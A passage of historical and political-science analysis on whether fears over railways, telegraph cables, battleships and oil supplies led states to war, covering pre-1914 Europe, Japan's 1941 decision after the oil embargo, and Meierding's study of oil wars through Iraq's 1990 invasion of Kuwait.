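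Japan did have complaints about the railway. Chinese companies had built competing lines, and the South Manchuria Railway's profits had fallen sharply as the world depression reduced trade. But protecting the railway's track and income did not require conquering northern Manchuria, hundreds of miles beyond the end of the line. The officers behind the plot wanted the whole region for its coal, iron and farmland, and as a base against the Soviet Union. The war of 1929 probably encouraged them, because it had shown that the Red Army was becoming more dangerous and Zhang's army was easy to beat.

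The railway provided both the pretext for this war and a means of fighting it. Japanese troops were already stationed along the track, and they used trains to reach the Chinese garrisons quickly. Japan's right to guard the railway had allowed it to keep an army inside China, where a few officers could start a war by themselves. Without that right, Japan would have had to invade from Korea or by sea, and its cabinet would have had to approve the war in advance. The cabinet might eventually have done so, because many Japanese leaders also wanted Manchuria's resources.

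## Cables, battleships and railways before the First World War

In the twenty years before 1914, Europe's great powers competed over telegraph cables, radio, battleships and a railway to the Persian Gulf. None of these contests led directly to war. But German leaders also worried about Russia's new railways and growing army, which they expected to be ready by about 1917. Many historians think this worry helped cause the First World War, though they disagree about how much.

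### Britain's hold on the telegraph cables

In 1892 British companies owned two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables, according to IndraStra's *All-Red Line* (2015). By 1908 their share had fallen to 56.2%, compared with 19.5% for the United States and 9.4% for France. Headrick gives these figures in *Radio Versus Cable* but thinks they understate Britain's military and political advantage. American firms owned the busiest Atlantic cables, but many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies. British firms also controlled the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China and the American company that ran a cable across the Pacific. A French or German telegram could therefore pass through British hands even if no British firm owned the cable.

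The British called their network the All Red Line, after the colour of the empire on maps. In 1902 it gained a Pacific link, jointly owned by six governments within the empire, from Vancouver to Australia and New Zealand. By 1911, according to Futility Closet's *Small World* (2016), an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa.

In 1898 France learned at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, how much control of telegraph lines mattered. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda in July after a two-year march. Kitchener arrived in September with gunboats and a much larger force, soon after his victory at Omdurman. He could report to London by telegraph, but Marchand had no line of his own. The French government therefore first heard about Marchand's position from the British, who said that he was short of supplies and that only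 Kitchener's victory had saved him. Marchand disagreed, but his account had to travel through British-controlled territory to Cairo. In early November France ordered him to leave.

Cables did not cause the Fashoda crisis, which brought Britain and France close to war. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* traces the crisis to colonial ambitions that the two countries could not both satisfy. France had stronger reasons to give way than a lack of news. Its navy was weaker, the Dreyfus affair had divided the country, and it did not want to fight Britain while Germany looked on.

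During the Boer War of 1899–1902, Britain began to read, censor or ban foreign telegrams. This angered France and Germany, and both governments supported new cables of their own. A German company opened a cable from Emden to New York by way of the Azores in 1900. A German-Dutch company later connected the Pacific island of Yap with Guam, Shanghai and the Dutch East Indies. Headrick calls the attempt to build rival networks hopeless, because cables were so expensive and British ships could cut them in wartime.

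In Copeland's theory, a state that expects to lose a vital supply may prefer to fight. But war with Britain would have caused the cut-off that France and Germany feared, and in peacetime British control of the cables led to snooping and delays more than the loss of anything essential. Building a second-rate alternative was much cheaper than going to war.

Scroll.in claims that this "telegraph arms race" helped bring the powers to the brink of war, but the passage it quotes from Headrick only partly supports this. Headrick wrote that instant communication made nervous governments more jittery in 1914, and it could have done so no matter who owned the cables.

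### Marconi's radio monopoly

Radio made it possible to send messages without using the cables, and Guglielmo Marconi's company opened the first transatlantic stations in 1907. A pair of stations then cost up to $4 million, compared with about $7 million for a cable, but cables were more reliable.

Marconi's company already had a strong position at sea. It supplied ships with equipment and operators, and it told the operators not to exchange messages with users of other systems, except in emergencies. Its shore stations might therefore not answer a ship that used a German set. The German government encouraged Siemens and AEG to found a competitor, Telefunken, and called an international conference in Berlin in 1903.

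Britain resisted at first, but in 1906 it signed a convention that required shore stations to accept messages from ships, whatever equipment the ships used. A similar rule for messages between ships became general only in 1912, after the *Titanic* sank.

The convention weakened Marconi's hold over its customers, but it benefited shipowners in every country, including Britain, because a radio is more useful when more stations answer it. It also gave Germany what it most wanted without Germany taking anything over.

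### Cutting the cables, and the dispute over Yap

Around midnight on 4–5 August 1914, as Britain entered the war, a coded telegram reached Dover. The British ship *Alert* sailed within an hour, according to GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'*, and cut the German cables in the English Channel. During the war the Allies captured some 20,000 nautical miles of German cable and diverted parts of it for their own use. Germany had to rely on radio, which its enemies could overhear, and on lines belonging to neutral countries.

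German attacks on British cables did much less damage. In November 1914 a German landing party raided the station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, but the staff had laid a fake cable, and the Germans cut it. According to IndraStra, the station could keep working. Both sides attacked cables and used them to fight, but neither had gone to war to get them.

The cables also caused a quarrel between Japan and the United States, two of the victors. Japan took Yap from Germany in 1914, and the peace conference let Japan govern it under a League of Nations mandate. The United States objected because Japan could interrupt or read American messages passing through the island. In a treaty of February 1922, the United States recognised the mandate, and Japan gave Americans the right to land and operate cables on Yap.

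Shortwave radio soon made such places less important. In 1924 Marconi showed that short waves could carry messages from England to Australia. From the beginning, a shortwave transmitter cost one-twentieth as much as a long-wave station of the same reach. Within six months of opening, the British Post Office's shortwave service had taken 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia. Britain still paid an estimated $2.5 million a year to keep its cables, because it knew that others could listen in on radio messages. Even before shortwave, by 1923, the United States and France each had more than four times as much long-distance radio power as the whole British Empire. Headrick concludes that Britain had lost its predominance in world communications; no country had fought a war to end it.

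### The Anglo-German naval race

A German fleet threatened Britain more seriously than German cables did, because Britain imported much of its food and depended on the sea to hold its empire together. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He thought this would deter Britain and make it accept Germany as an equal world power. His first programme, in 1898, included nineteen battleships and was to cost 58 million marks a year for seven years, according to Weapons and Warfare.

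Tirpitz knew that Britain might attack before the German fleet was ready. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the fleet in harbour, much as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The king rejected the idea. Britain had a reason for preventive war, but it could also build more warships than Germany.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. History Learning Site lists the new battleships of each country by year. The totals from its list show how briefly the race was close:

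| Period | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1909 | 8 | 7 |
| 1910–1914 | 21 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 17 |

The list leaves out battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour. The historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) includes them and ships still under construction, and counts 45 British and 26 German ships at the outbreak of war. On either count Britain had about 1.7 ships for each German one, more than the 1.5 that Tirpitz had planned for.

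Money decided the naval race between Britain and Germany. British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907 to nearly £50 million just before the war. In 1909 the Liberal government proposed new taxes to pay for the ships and old-age pensions, and it accepted a constitutional crisis to pass them. The German government found it much harder to raise taxes, and critics there increasingly wanted the money spent on the army.

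The date when Germany gave up is less clear. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to discuss a limit on shipbuilding. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, Britain refused, and Germany passed another navy bill that year. But Germany also enlarged its army significantly through laws passed in 1912 and 1913, and in 1913 Tirpitz said publicly that he could accept sixteen British battleships for every ten German ones. The government had therefore largely conceded the race by about 1912, although Bönker writes that navy leaders were still struggling to admit it in 1914.

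Bönker also concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war. The race left Britain and Germany suspicious of each other and affected Britain's thinking when Germany invaded Belgium. He thinks it also had a more indirect effect, because losing it added to German leaders' panic that their country would lose its place as a world power. One race cannot show whether arms races generally lead to war. Answering that question requires statistics on many disputes.

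### The Baghdad railway

In 1899 a German group won a concession from the Ottoman Empire to extend its railway in Anatolia to Baghdad. The Ottoman government guaranteed the group a minimum income for each kilometre of track and let it build harbours and irrigation works along the route. Wikipedia's *Berlin–Baghdad railway* says the Ottomans had rejected a Russian plan because they feared Russian influence, and that a British plan collapsed when the Boer War began.

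Britain did not want another great power to control a fast route towards India, and British firms dominated shipping on the rivers of Mesopotamia. Maloney (1959), in *The Berlin-Baghdad Railway as a Cause of World War I*, also says that Britain feared a German naval base on the Persian Gulf and made Kuwait a protectorate for this reason. However, the sheikh of Kuwait signed his agreement with Britain in January 1899, ten months before the German concession, when Britain was also worried about a Russian railway scheme. Russia objected to the German line because the Ottomans could use it to send troops towards the Caucasus and Germany could use it to sell goods in northern Persia.

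The governments dealt with these objections one at a time. In 1911 Russia stopped opposing the line in return for German recognition of its special position in northern Persia. France and Germany divided up their railway interests in the Ottoman Empire in February 1914. An article in The Quarterly Review (1917) follows the British negotiations up to a draft agreement in June 1914. The railway would end at Basra, the Germans would not extend it to the Gulf without British consent, two British directors would join the board, and British goods would pay the same rates as German ones.

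Germany could give Britain a veto over the last stretch of track and still have a railway to Baghdad. Construction was also slow enough to leave plenty of time to negotiate. In 1914 the line still had gaps in the mountains of southern Anatolia.

The negotiators initialled the draft on 15 June, thirteen days before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo. It is hard to call the railway an important cause of the war when its main opponents had accepted it just before the fighting began. However, the war came before the draft could take effect, and the parties might have quarrelled again.

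### Russia's railways and the German war plan

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its plan, usually named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send most of the army against France first and leave a small force in the east. The plan could work only if Russia needed several weeks to assemble its army. France was lending Russia money for railways towards the German border, and in 1914 Russia adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. Once both were complete, Germany would no longer be able to count on having time to defeat France first.

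On 20 May 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, shared a car back from a reception at Potsdam with Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the Foreign Office, according to a book on the war by LZT Thüringen, a German civic education agency. By Jagow's account, which Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial Moltke Calls War Without Delay* quotes, Moltke said there was no alternative to a preventive war while Germany "could still more or less pass the test". He thought its enemies would be too strong in two or three years.

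German generals had asked for preventive war before. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke's uncle did so in 1875 and 1887, and Schlieffen in 1905, but their governments did not agree. The generals' fear of decline therefore cannot explain the war of 1914 by itself. It matters whether the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had come to share that fear.

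Lambi's *Epilogue Conclusions* describes a German army that saw a good opportunity in 1914. The General Staff and the war ministry believed that German howitzers and rifles were better than the enemy's, and that a change in the length of military service had temporarily weakened France. Other historians have found more pessimism. Moltke had predicted a long and exhausting war with France as early as 1905, and during the July crisis he wrote that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades. These accounts are compatible, because a general may think his chances are poor now and expect them to get worse.

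### How far preventive thinking explains July 1914

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders decided in early July 1914 to use the assassination to start a war against France and Russia. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate his evidence. Trachtenberg mainly objects that Fischer misread important documents. For example, Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote to the German ambassador in London on 18 July that Russia was not ready to fight now but would be in a few years. Fischer took this as an argument for fighting at once. Trachtenberg thinks Jagow meant that an unready Russia would probably stay out, so Austria-Hungary could punish Serbia without causing a general war.

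Trachtenberg still thinks preventive reasoning mattered. His best evidence is Bethmann's remark, made in private in February 1918, that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Bethmann said the generals had told him Germany could fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. But in 1918 he had reason to shift responsibility to the army. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking in these terms in 1914. Otte believes he was trying to keep the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia from spreading.

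Copeland argues, by contrast, that Germany preferred a continental war to a small one against Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to defeat Russia. Stephen Schuker agrees that Germany alone looked for an excuse to strike first, but doubts that it had much to fear. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways. Robert Jervis thinks the fear was not unreasonable. Whether German leaders believed in the threat matters more for explaining the war than whether their fear was justified.

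Trachtenberg also finds preventive thinking on the other side. General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that, strategically, France would never have a better occasion. Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred peace and mobilised because they thought, correctly, that Germany was about to attack. If Copeland is right, their motive was closer to pre-emption than to prevention.

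The evidence seems to fit best with the view that German leaders were gambling. They hoped Russia would stay out, but accepted the risk of a larger war partly because they expected Germany to be weaker later. They need not have planned in early July to start a world war, and this view is consistent with Bethmann's obvious dismay at the end of the month, when he said that control had been lost. Russia's railways were therefore one reason German leaders feared a shift in power, along with its soldiers and guns.

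It is hard to say what Germany would have done if Russia had not been rearming. Austria-Hungary would still have wanted to punish Serbia. Germany might have restrained its ally, as Bethmann had wanted to do in early 1913, or it might have supported Austria-Hungary more readily because Russia seemed less likely to intervene.

### Why Germany and Russia made no deal

The disputes over Yap, radio and the Baghdad railway all had solutions that gave each side something it could use immediately, such as a landing right or a seat on a board. If one side later broke the agreement, the other would lose money or convenience, and could sometimes build a replacement. But if Germany had accepted a Russian promise not to exploit Russia's stronger army, and Russia had broken that promise in 1917, Germany might have lost a war. The condition for preventive war depends on this sort of sudden and lasting change.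 Russia could have offered to build fewer railways towards Germany, but that would have slowed its own defence and upset the French, who were paying for the lines.

However, nobody seems to have tried to negotiate such a limit, so we can only guess that it would have failed. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little attention the continental powers gave even to the terms of a settlement over Serbia.

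Niall Ferguson, whose work Jervis and colleagues discuss, points out that Germany was spending only about 3.5% of its national income on defence just before the war. He argues that its economy could have supported a larger army, but that its political system made the money too hard to raise. If so, Germany's chances in a war with Russia were getting worse in 1914 partly because its leaders could not raise taxes to keep up, the way the British government had in 1909 in response to the German fleet.

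## Oil and Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, four months after losing access to American oil. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, counts the decision to attack among the best documented in history. The records show that Japanese leaders worried about how many months their oil would last, and that the army refused to leave China, which was Washington's main condition for selling Japan oil again.

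### Where Japan's oil came from

Japan's own wells produced less than a tenth of the oil it used. The United States supplied about 80% of its oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) puts the American share at 50%, with another 25% from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. By either estimate, Japan could not replace American oil without getting much more from the Indies.

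The Japanese government had seen the danger years before. According to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*, a 1934 law let the government control oil imports, set quotas and fix prices, partly to prepare for war. Another law set out a seven-year plan to make synthetic fuel from coal by 1943, but the programme failed. Meanwhile, Japan kept buying American oil.

Lehmann (2009) argues that the United States had helped create this dependence through its policy towards Britain and the Netherlands after the First World War. On his account, the United States used the 1941 embargo to deliberately exploit a weakness it had cultivated for two decades.

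### China and Indochina

In 1936 the army's programme of expansion became official policy. It called for a "firm position" on the Asian mainland and expansion into southeast Asia to obtain bases and raw materials. War with China began in July 1937 and soon grew much larger than the army had expected. The war used up oil that Japan could hardly spare and turned the United States against Japan.

The United States tightened its trade restrictions on Japan in stages. It ended the two countries' commercial treaty in January 1940, restricted exports of aviation fuel that July and banned exports of scrap iron in the autumn. It kept selling Japan other oil because President Roosevelt feared that a complete embargo would push Japan into attacking the Indies. Meanwhile, Germany had conquered France and the Netherlands, which could now give their Asian colonies little help. In September 1940 Japan sent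 troops into northern French Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy.

Japan also tried to buy more oil from the Indies. In late 1940 the oil companies there agreed to sell it about 1.8 million tons, roughly half of what it had asked for. Further talks with the Dutch colonial government collapsed on 17 June 1941. Japanese officers later recalled in *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political* that hopes of getting this oil peacefully had always been strong, so they had seen no need for detailed plans for defence against Britain.

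At an Imperial Conference on 2 July, held in the Emperor's presence, Japan's leaders decided to keep negotiating with the United States but also to advance into Indochina and Thailand, even at the risk of war with Britain and America. Later that month they demanded bases in southern Indochina, within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the Indies. On 24 July Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it agreed to make the colony neutral. Japanese troops moved into the south the next day.

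### How the freeze became an embargo

Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July, against the advice of Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy. The order did not forbid oil sales. Japan could still apply for a licence to buy oil, but it also needed permission to pay with its frozen dollars.

Japan never received permission to buy the oil. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, held up the approvals while his superior, Cordell Hull, was away from Washington, according to Friar Musings' *When Dialogue Became Distraction*. By the time Hull looked into the matter in September, resuming sales would have seemed like a retreat. Japan could not buy oil from Britain or the Dutch government in exile instead, because both had joined the freeze.

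If Acheson turned flexible restrictions into a total oil embargo, Roosevelt may never have properly weighed the risk of one. Lehmann's view that the embargo was purposeful implies that Roosevelt did weigh it. Under either account, the Japanese government could see that oil shipments had stopped.

### How many months of oil Japan had left

Japanese officials' estimates of how long oil would last differed widely because they counted different stocks. On 29 July the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) compared wartime needs with stocks that the armed forces had not yet received. On that basis, crude oil would last four to six months, aviation fuel one to five months, and heavy oil a month and a half.

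The navy had large oil stocks of its own. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time, and advised leaving the Tripartite Pact and reaching an agreement with the United States. The army thought there was enough oil to fight.

According to a passage quoted in *The “Blood and Nukes for Oil” Wars*, Japan's total oil reserves in September were 50 million barrels, and its navy consumed 2,900 barrels an hour. At that rate, about 25 million barrels a year, the navy alone would have used up the reserves in two years.

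At the Imperial Conference of 6 September 1941, Planning Board President Suzuki warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, 1941). He said that if Japan captured the main points in the south within three or four months, it could start receiving oil, rubber, tin and other materials after about six months and make full use of them after two years. In the meantime, industrial output might fall by half, partly because the armed forces would need so many ships.

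Waiting would also weaken Japan's position at sea. In late 1941 Japan had about 70% of the warship tonnage of the United States, but its planners expected American shipbuilding to reduce this to about 30% by 1944. The embargo made this shift in power much faster, because within two years the Japanese navy would lack the fuel to leave port.

### The talks with Washington

In August the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, agreed only if Konoye would use it to press for expansion to the south. Washington replied that the two countries had to settle their main differences first.

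The *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* stated that Japan would decide on war if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October. Its appendix lists Japan's minimum demands, the first of which was that America and Britain not obstruct its settlement of the war in China. They were also to acquire no military rights in Thailand, the Indies, China or the Soviet Far East, and to restore normal trade. In return, Japan offered not to use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbouring country except China, and to leave Indochina once there was peace in the region.

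On 12 October Konoye and his foreign minister raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China. Minutes published by JACAR, a Japanese archive, show that Tojo strongly opposed it. Konoye resigned a few days later and Tojo replaced him. Another Imperial Conference, on 5 November, decided to attack in early December if the talks had not succeeded by then.

Japan made its last offer on 20 November. It would move its troops out of southern Indochina at once if the United States supplied oil, helped it to obtain goods from the Indies and stopped interfering with Japanese efforts in China. American officials drafted a reply proposing a three-month truce that would have allowed Japan some oil for civilian use, but they dropped it after China objected and Britain showed little enthusiasm. On 26 November Hull sent a note asking Japan to leave both China and Indochina. According to Friar Musings'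 *From Dialogue to War*, Japan's leaders took the note as a humiliating ultimatum. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor had already sailed, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. Japan's leaders made the final decision for war on 1 December.

### Why Japan attacked Pearl Harbor as well as the Indies

The oil Japan wanted was in the Dutch East Indies, so Japan might have attacked only there. In August its planners considered four routes. One was to take the Indies first, but this would expose Japanese forces to attack from the Philippines, an American possession, and from British Malaya. Another, which the navy preferred, was to start with the Philippines and move south in stages, but the army thought this would give the Allies time to strengthen Malaya and the Indies.

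The army liked a third plan, which began with Malaya and left the Philippines until last, because it might delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines would lie across the route from the oilfields to Japan. The services compromised on attacking Malaya and the Philippines at the same time and then converging on the Indies.

These August plans did not include Pearl Harbor, although Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, had first considered a carrier raid there around the start of 1941. According to Financial History (2020), he saw the raid partly as a way to protect the flank of the southern advance. Japan was therefore willing to fight the United States mainly because it did not trust the Americans to stay out while tankers sailed past the Philippines. That distrust may have been justified, since Roosevelt privately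 promised Britain support in early December, but Congress had made no such promise.

### What the captured oilfields produced

Japanese forces conquered the Indies by March 1942. The Dutch had damaged many of the wells and refineries, but Japanese engineers repaired them faster than planners had expected. The southern fields yielded about 26 million barrels in 1942 and 50 million in 1943, compared with 65 million in 1940. Getting this oil to Japan was harder. The figures below, in millions of barrels, compare the forecast given at the November conference with the amounts that reached Japan.

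| Year of the war | Forecast | Reached Japan, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| First (1942) | 2 | 10 |
| Second (1943) | 13 | 15 |
| Third (1944) | 28 | 5 |

Even if the forecast had been right, Japan would have had less than a million barrels of oil above its emergency reserve at the end of the second year. American submarines then sank the tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil reached Japan. The Cabinet Planning Board had warned in July 1941 that Japan would lose more shipping than it built unless it immediately secured command of the sea and air bases in the south. Japan did secure them, but its ships were still vulnerable to submarines.

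### Three explanations

Copeland argues that Japan went to war because its trade expectations collapsed. Its leaders had worried about access to foreign markets and raw materials since the depression, and by late 1941 they no longer believed they could buy what they needed to remain a great power. They therefore chose to fight while they still had oil.

The political scientist Scott Sagan emphasises the failure of deterrence. Washington hoped that economic pressure and a fleet in Hawaii would stop Japan, but the threat left Japan's leaders to choose between a war they might well lose and a retreat from China, both of which they hated. On this view, they took a calculated gamble. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, similarly concludes that the Americans overestimated the power of economic sanctions and underestimated the influence of fear and honour. He adds that Japan also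 failed to deter the United States, because it underestimated how determined an angry American public would be.

Meierding (2021), in *The Oil Wars Myth*, treats Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies as an oil campaign, a grab for oil within a war that began for other aims. In her conclusion, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she stresses that leaders launched such campaigns only after trying every other way to meet their needs. But Walker (2024), in *Oil Empire and Japan’s Southern Advance*, calls the Pacific War a resource war fought to capture the Dutch oilfields.

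In *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), Colgan also objects to Meierding's classification. He thinks it is odd to treat Japan's attack as one more campaign, because it brought in new opponents and greatly enlarged the war. He adds that a war can still be about oil even if the attacker tried other options first. Both points seem right, but Meierding can still point out that Japan needed so much oil, and could no longer buy it, largely because of the war in China.

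### What evidence would separate them

Extending the earlier example of a threatened supply shows where these explanations differ. In that example, continued trade was worth 100 to the buyer, a cut-off −60 and a war to capture its own supply 20. Suppose the buyer can restore trade by making a concession. If leaving China would cost Japan's leaders more than 80, they prefer war even if they are certain that oil shipments will resume. If they only have to leave southern Indochina, at a cost of 30, they prefer a deal if they think the supplier is at least 69% likely to keep its word.

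Meierding's explanation depends most on how much Japan's leaders valued China, Sagan's on how much the United States demanded, and Copeland's on whether Japan could trust its suppliers.

At the meeting of 12 October, Tojo refused to withdraw from China although he knew what the embargo was doing to Japan's oil stocks. This is strong evidence that he would not give up China for oil, and nothing suggests that a firmer American promise of oil would have changed his mind. The army had already lost well over 100,000 men in China and did not want to admit that they had died for nothing.

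Japan's response to the truce that Washington drafted but never sent would have been the best evidence on the size of the demand. If Japan had accepted it and called back the fleet, that would have favoured Sagan. Japan's own offer of 20 November suggests that some truce was possible, but it also required the United States to stop helping China. The National Interest's *How Imperial Japan's War on China Led to War with America* points out that such a deal might have averted the war at China's expense.

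To favor Copeland's account over the others, we would need evidence that Japanese leaders rejected terms they otherwise liked because they expected another cut-off. In the records, leaders often express fear about the future. In November, for example, Tojo warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within a few years if it simply waited. But he was comparing war with a continuing embargo, and Sagan's account also predicts that fear.

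The timing of events also doesn't establish whether oil drove Japan to war. The army began training three divisions for tropical warfare in December 1940, and Japan decided to risk war in July 1941, before the United States froze Japanese assets. This suggests that the embargo did not create Japan's wish to expand. But officers often plan for wars that never happen, and earlier American restrictions had already given Japan reason to doubt its supplies.

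Most plausibly, the threat to Japan's oil supply largely determined when and where it attacked. The war in China explains why Japan would not accept the conditions for getting the oil back. With large oilfields of its own, Japan would probably still have been fighting in China in December 1941, but it would have had much less reason to attack the Indies or the United States.

### Germany's drive for the Caucasus in 1942

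Germany made a lot of synthetic fuel from coal and imported oil from Romania. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXI-48* describes how Germany's conquests in western Europe left it with an energy deficit, because the countries it now controlled also needed fuel. It also bought oil from the Soviet Union until June 1941, when it lost that supply by invading.

Colgan thinks Hitler's wish for the Caucasus oilfields strongly influenced his decision to invade the Soviet Union. But Hitler also wanted to gain land for German settlement, destroy communism and end Britain's hopes of a Soviet ally. In the first year, German forces advanced mostly towards Leningrad, Moscow and Ukraine. Germany made the oilfields its main objective only in the summer offensive of 1942, after the first year's campaign had failed to defeat the Soviet Union.

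German troops reached Maikop, the nearest field, in August and found that the Soviets had wrecked the wells. They got almost no oil there before retreating in January 1943, and never reached the much larger fields at Baku. Meierding's term fits Germany better than Japan because Germany was already at war with the country whose oil it tried to seize, while Japan had to start wars with several new opponents.

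### When an embargo leads to war

Japan's case shows that cutting off a state's oil can lead it to attack when it might otherwise have waited. It does not show that embargoes usually have this effect, and several other states endured oil embargoes without starting a war to capture a new supply.

In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. American officials discussed seizing oilfields, but the oil companies supplied both countries with oil from elsewhere. Prices rose steeply, yet neither country faced losing its whole supply, and the embargo on the United States ended within six months. South Africa, which was under oil embargoes for years, bought oil through middlemen at high prices and made fuel from coal, which Japan had failed to do on a large enough scale.

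Japan had no such alternatives in 1941, because all of its major suppliers had joined the embargo. Its reserves were large enough to start a war but too small to wait out the embargo, so fighting became a worse option with every month of delay. An embargo on something that gets used up, like oil, puts more time pressure on the buyer than export controls on chips, because chips already bought keep working. Japan also had a replacement supply within reach, in colonies that their European rulers could barely defend, whereas South Africa had no weakly defended oilfield nearby.

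The suppliers' demands mattered as much as the shortage. Arab producers wanted the United States to change its policy towards Israel, a much smaller concession than Japan would have made by leaving China. In 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia but left out oil. Mussolini later told Hitler that oil sanctions would have forced him to withdraw within a week. He may have been exaggerating, but Italy had no oil-producing territory it could seize, as Japan had in the Dutch East Indies, so giving way might have been its best option.

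## Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and other supposed wars for oil

Meierding's verdict on Japan is part of a larger study, *The Oil Wars Myth*, in which she asks whether any state has started a major war mainly to get oil. She identified 180 conflicts between countries from 1912 to 2010 over territory that contained oil or gas, or was thought to. They ranged from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to the two world wars (Meierding 2020, *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*). Her count starts in 1912 because she thinks oil was not valuable enough to fight over before then.

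She then sorted the conflicts by how severe they were and what the participants wanted.

| Category | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | Severe conflict, started largely to obtain oil | None | None |
| Oil gambit | Severe conflict to seize oil for a broader political purpose | 1 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 |
| Oil campaign | Attack for oil during a war that began for other reasons | A few | British capture of Mosul, 1918 |
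| Oil spat | Minor conflict, largely over oil | Fewer than 20 | Clashes between Greece and Turkey |
| Red herring | Conflict in oil territory with other motives | Over 85% of the total | Iran–Iraq War, 1980–1988 |

The oil spats were short and mostly bloodless, usually between countries that were already hostile, and none grew into a larger war. Emma Ashford, who criticizes the book in the roundtable by Karam and colleagues, agrees that a little research into each of the red herrings is enough to rule out oil as the real motive.

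### Four obstacles to seizing oil

In a short version of the argument on Good Authority, a political science website, Meierding says people wrongly assume that captured oil is worth as much to a country as its own. She names four obstacles to profiting from it. An invasion can wreck the wells and pipelines. The invader has to occupy the territory for years, often against local resistance. Other states may respond with sanctions or force, partly because they do not want one country to control too much of the world's oil. Foreign oil companies may also refuse to invest in conquered territory.

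Suppose an oilfield is worth 100 to its present owner. If an invasion destroys a fifth of its value, 80 is left. If foreign companies then stay away and output halves, the field is worth 40. A garrison costing 25 reduces that to 15, and sanctions costing 20 turn it into a loss of 5, before counting the cost of the invasion. An importer can also buy the oil instead. According to *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, states avoided classic oil wars both when oil cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145.

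Meierding suggests that states fought more readily for gold, spices, salt and iron than for oil because nationalism and rules against conquest had not yet become strong. Chile's conquest of the nitrate fields also came before those changes. But she doubts that oil is unusual today, citing Aaron Wolf's finding that states fought no wars and only seven skirmishes over water between 1918 and 1994.

### Iraq's quarrel with Kuwait

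Iraq ended its war with Iran in 1988 owing an estimated $80 billion to Arab states, Western governments and other creditors. Kuwait, one of the lenders, refused to cancel what Iraq owed it. Kuwait also pushed down the price of oil by producing more than its quota from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Iraq claimed to lose $1 billion in revenue for every dollar that the price of a barrel fell, according to Informed Comment (2011). The price fell by about six dollars in the first half of 1990.

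Kuwait had less reason than Iraq to mind low oil prices. History News Network's *30 Years Later* points out that Kuwait owned refineries and thousands of filling stations in Europe, which gained customers when oil was cheap. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, describes two further disputes. Iraq accused Kuwait of drilling at a slant into the Rumayla oilfield on their border, and it demanded the islands of Bubiyan and Warbah, which lie beside Iraq's narrow outlet to the Persian Gulf. Earlier Iraqi rulers had claimed all of Kuwait.

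Iraqi officials pressed Kuwait in meetings during the first half of 1990. In July Kuwait agreed to keep to its oil quota, but Iraq could not make it do so for long. This commitment problem would have been easier to solve than most, since Iraq could have monitored Kuwait's output and threatened to invade later if Kuwait exceeded its quota. But according to History News Network, Saddam Hussein had told the Republican Guard to prepare for an invasion by June, before Kuwait conceded. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

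### Saddam's fear of the United States

American forces captured many of the Iraqi government's records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam's discussions with his advisers. Historians have used English translations of these from a research centre, since closed, at the National Defense University in Washington (Chardell 2023).

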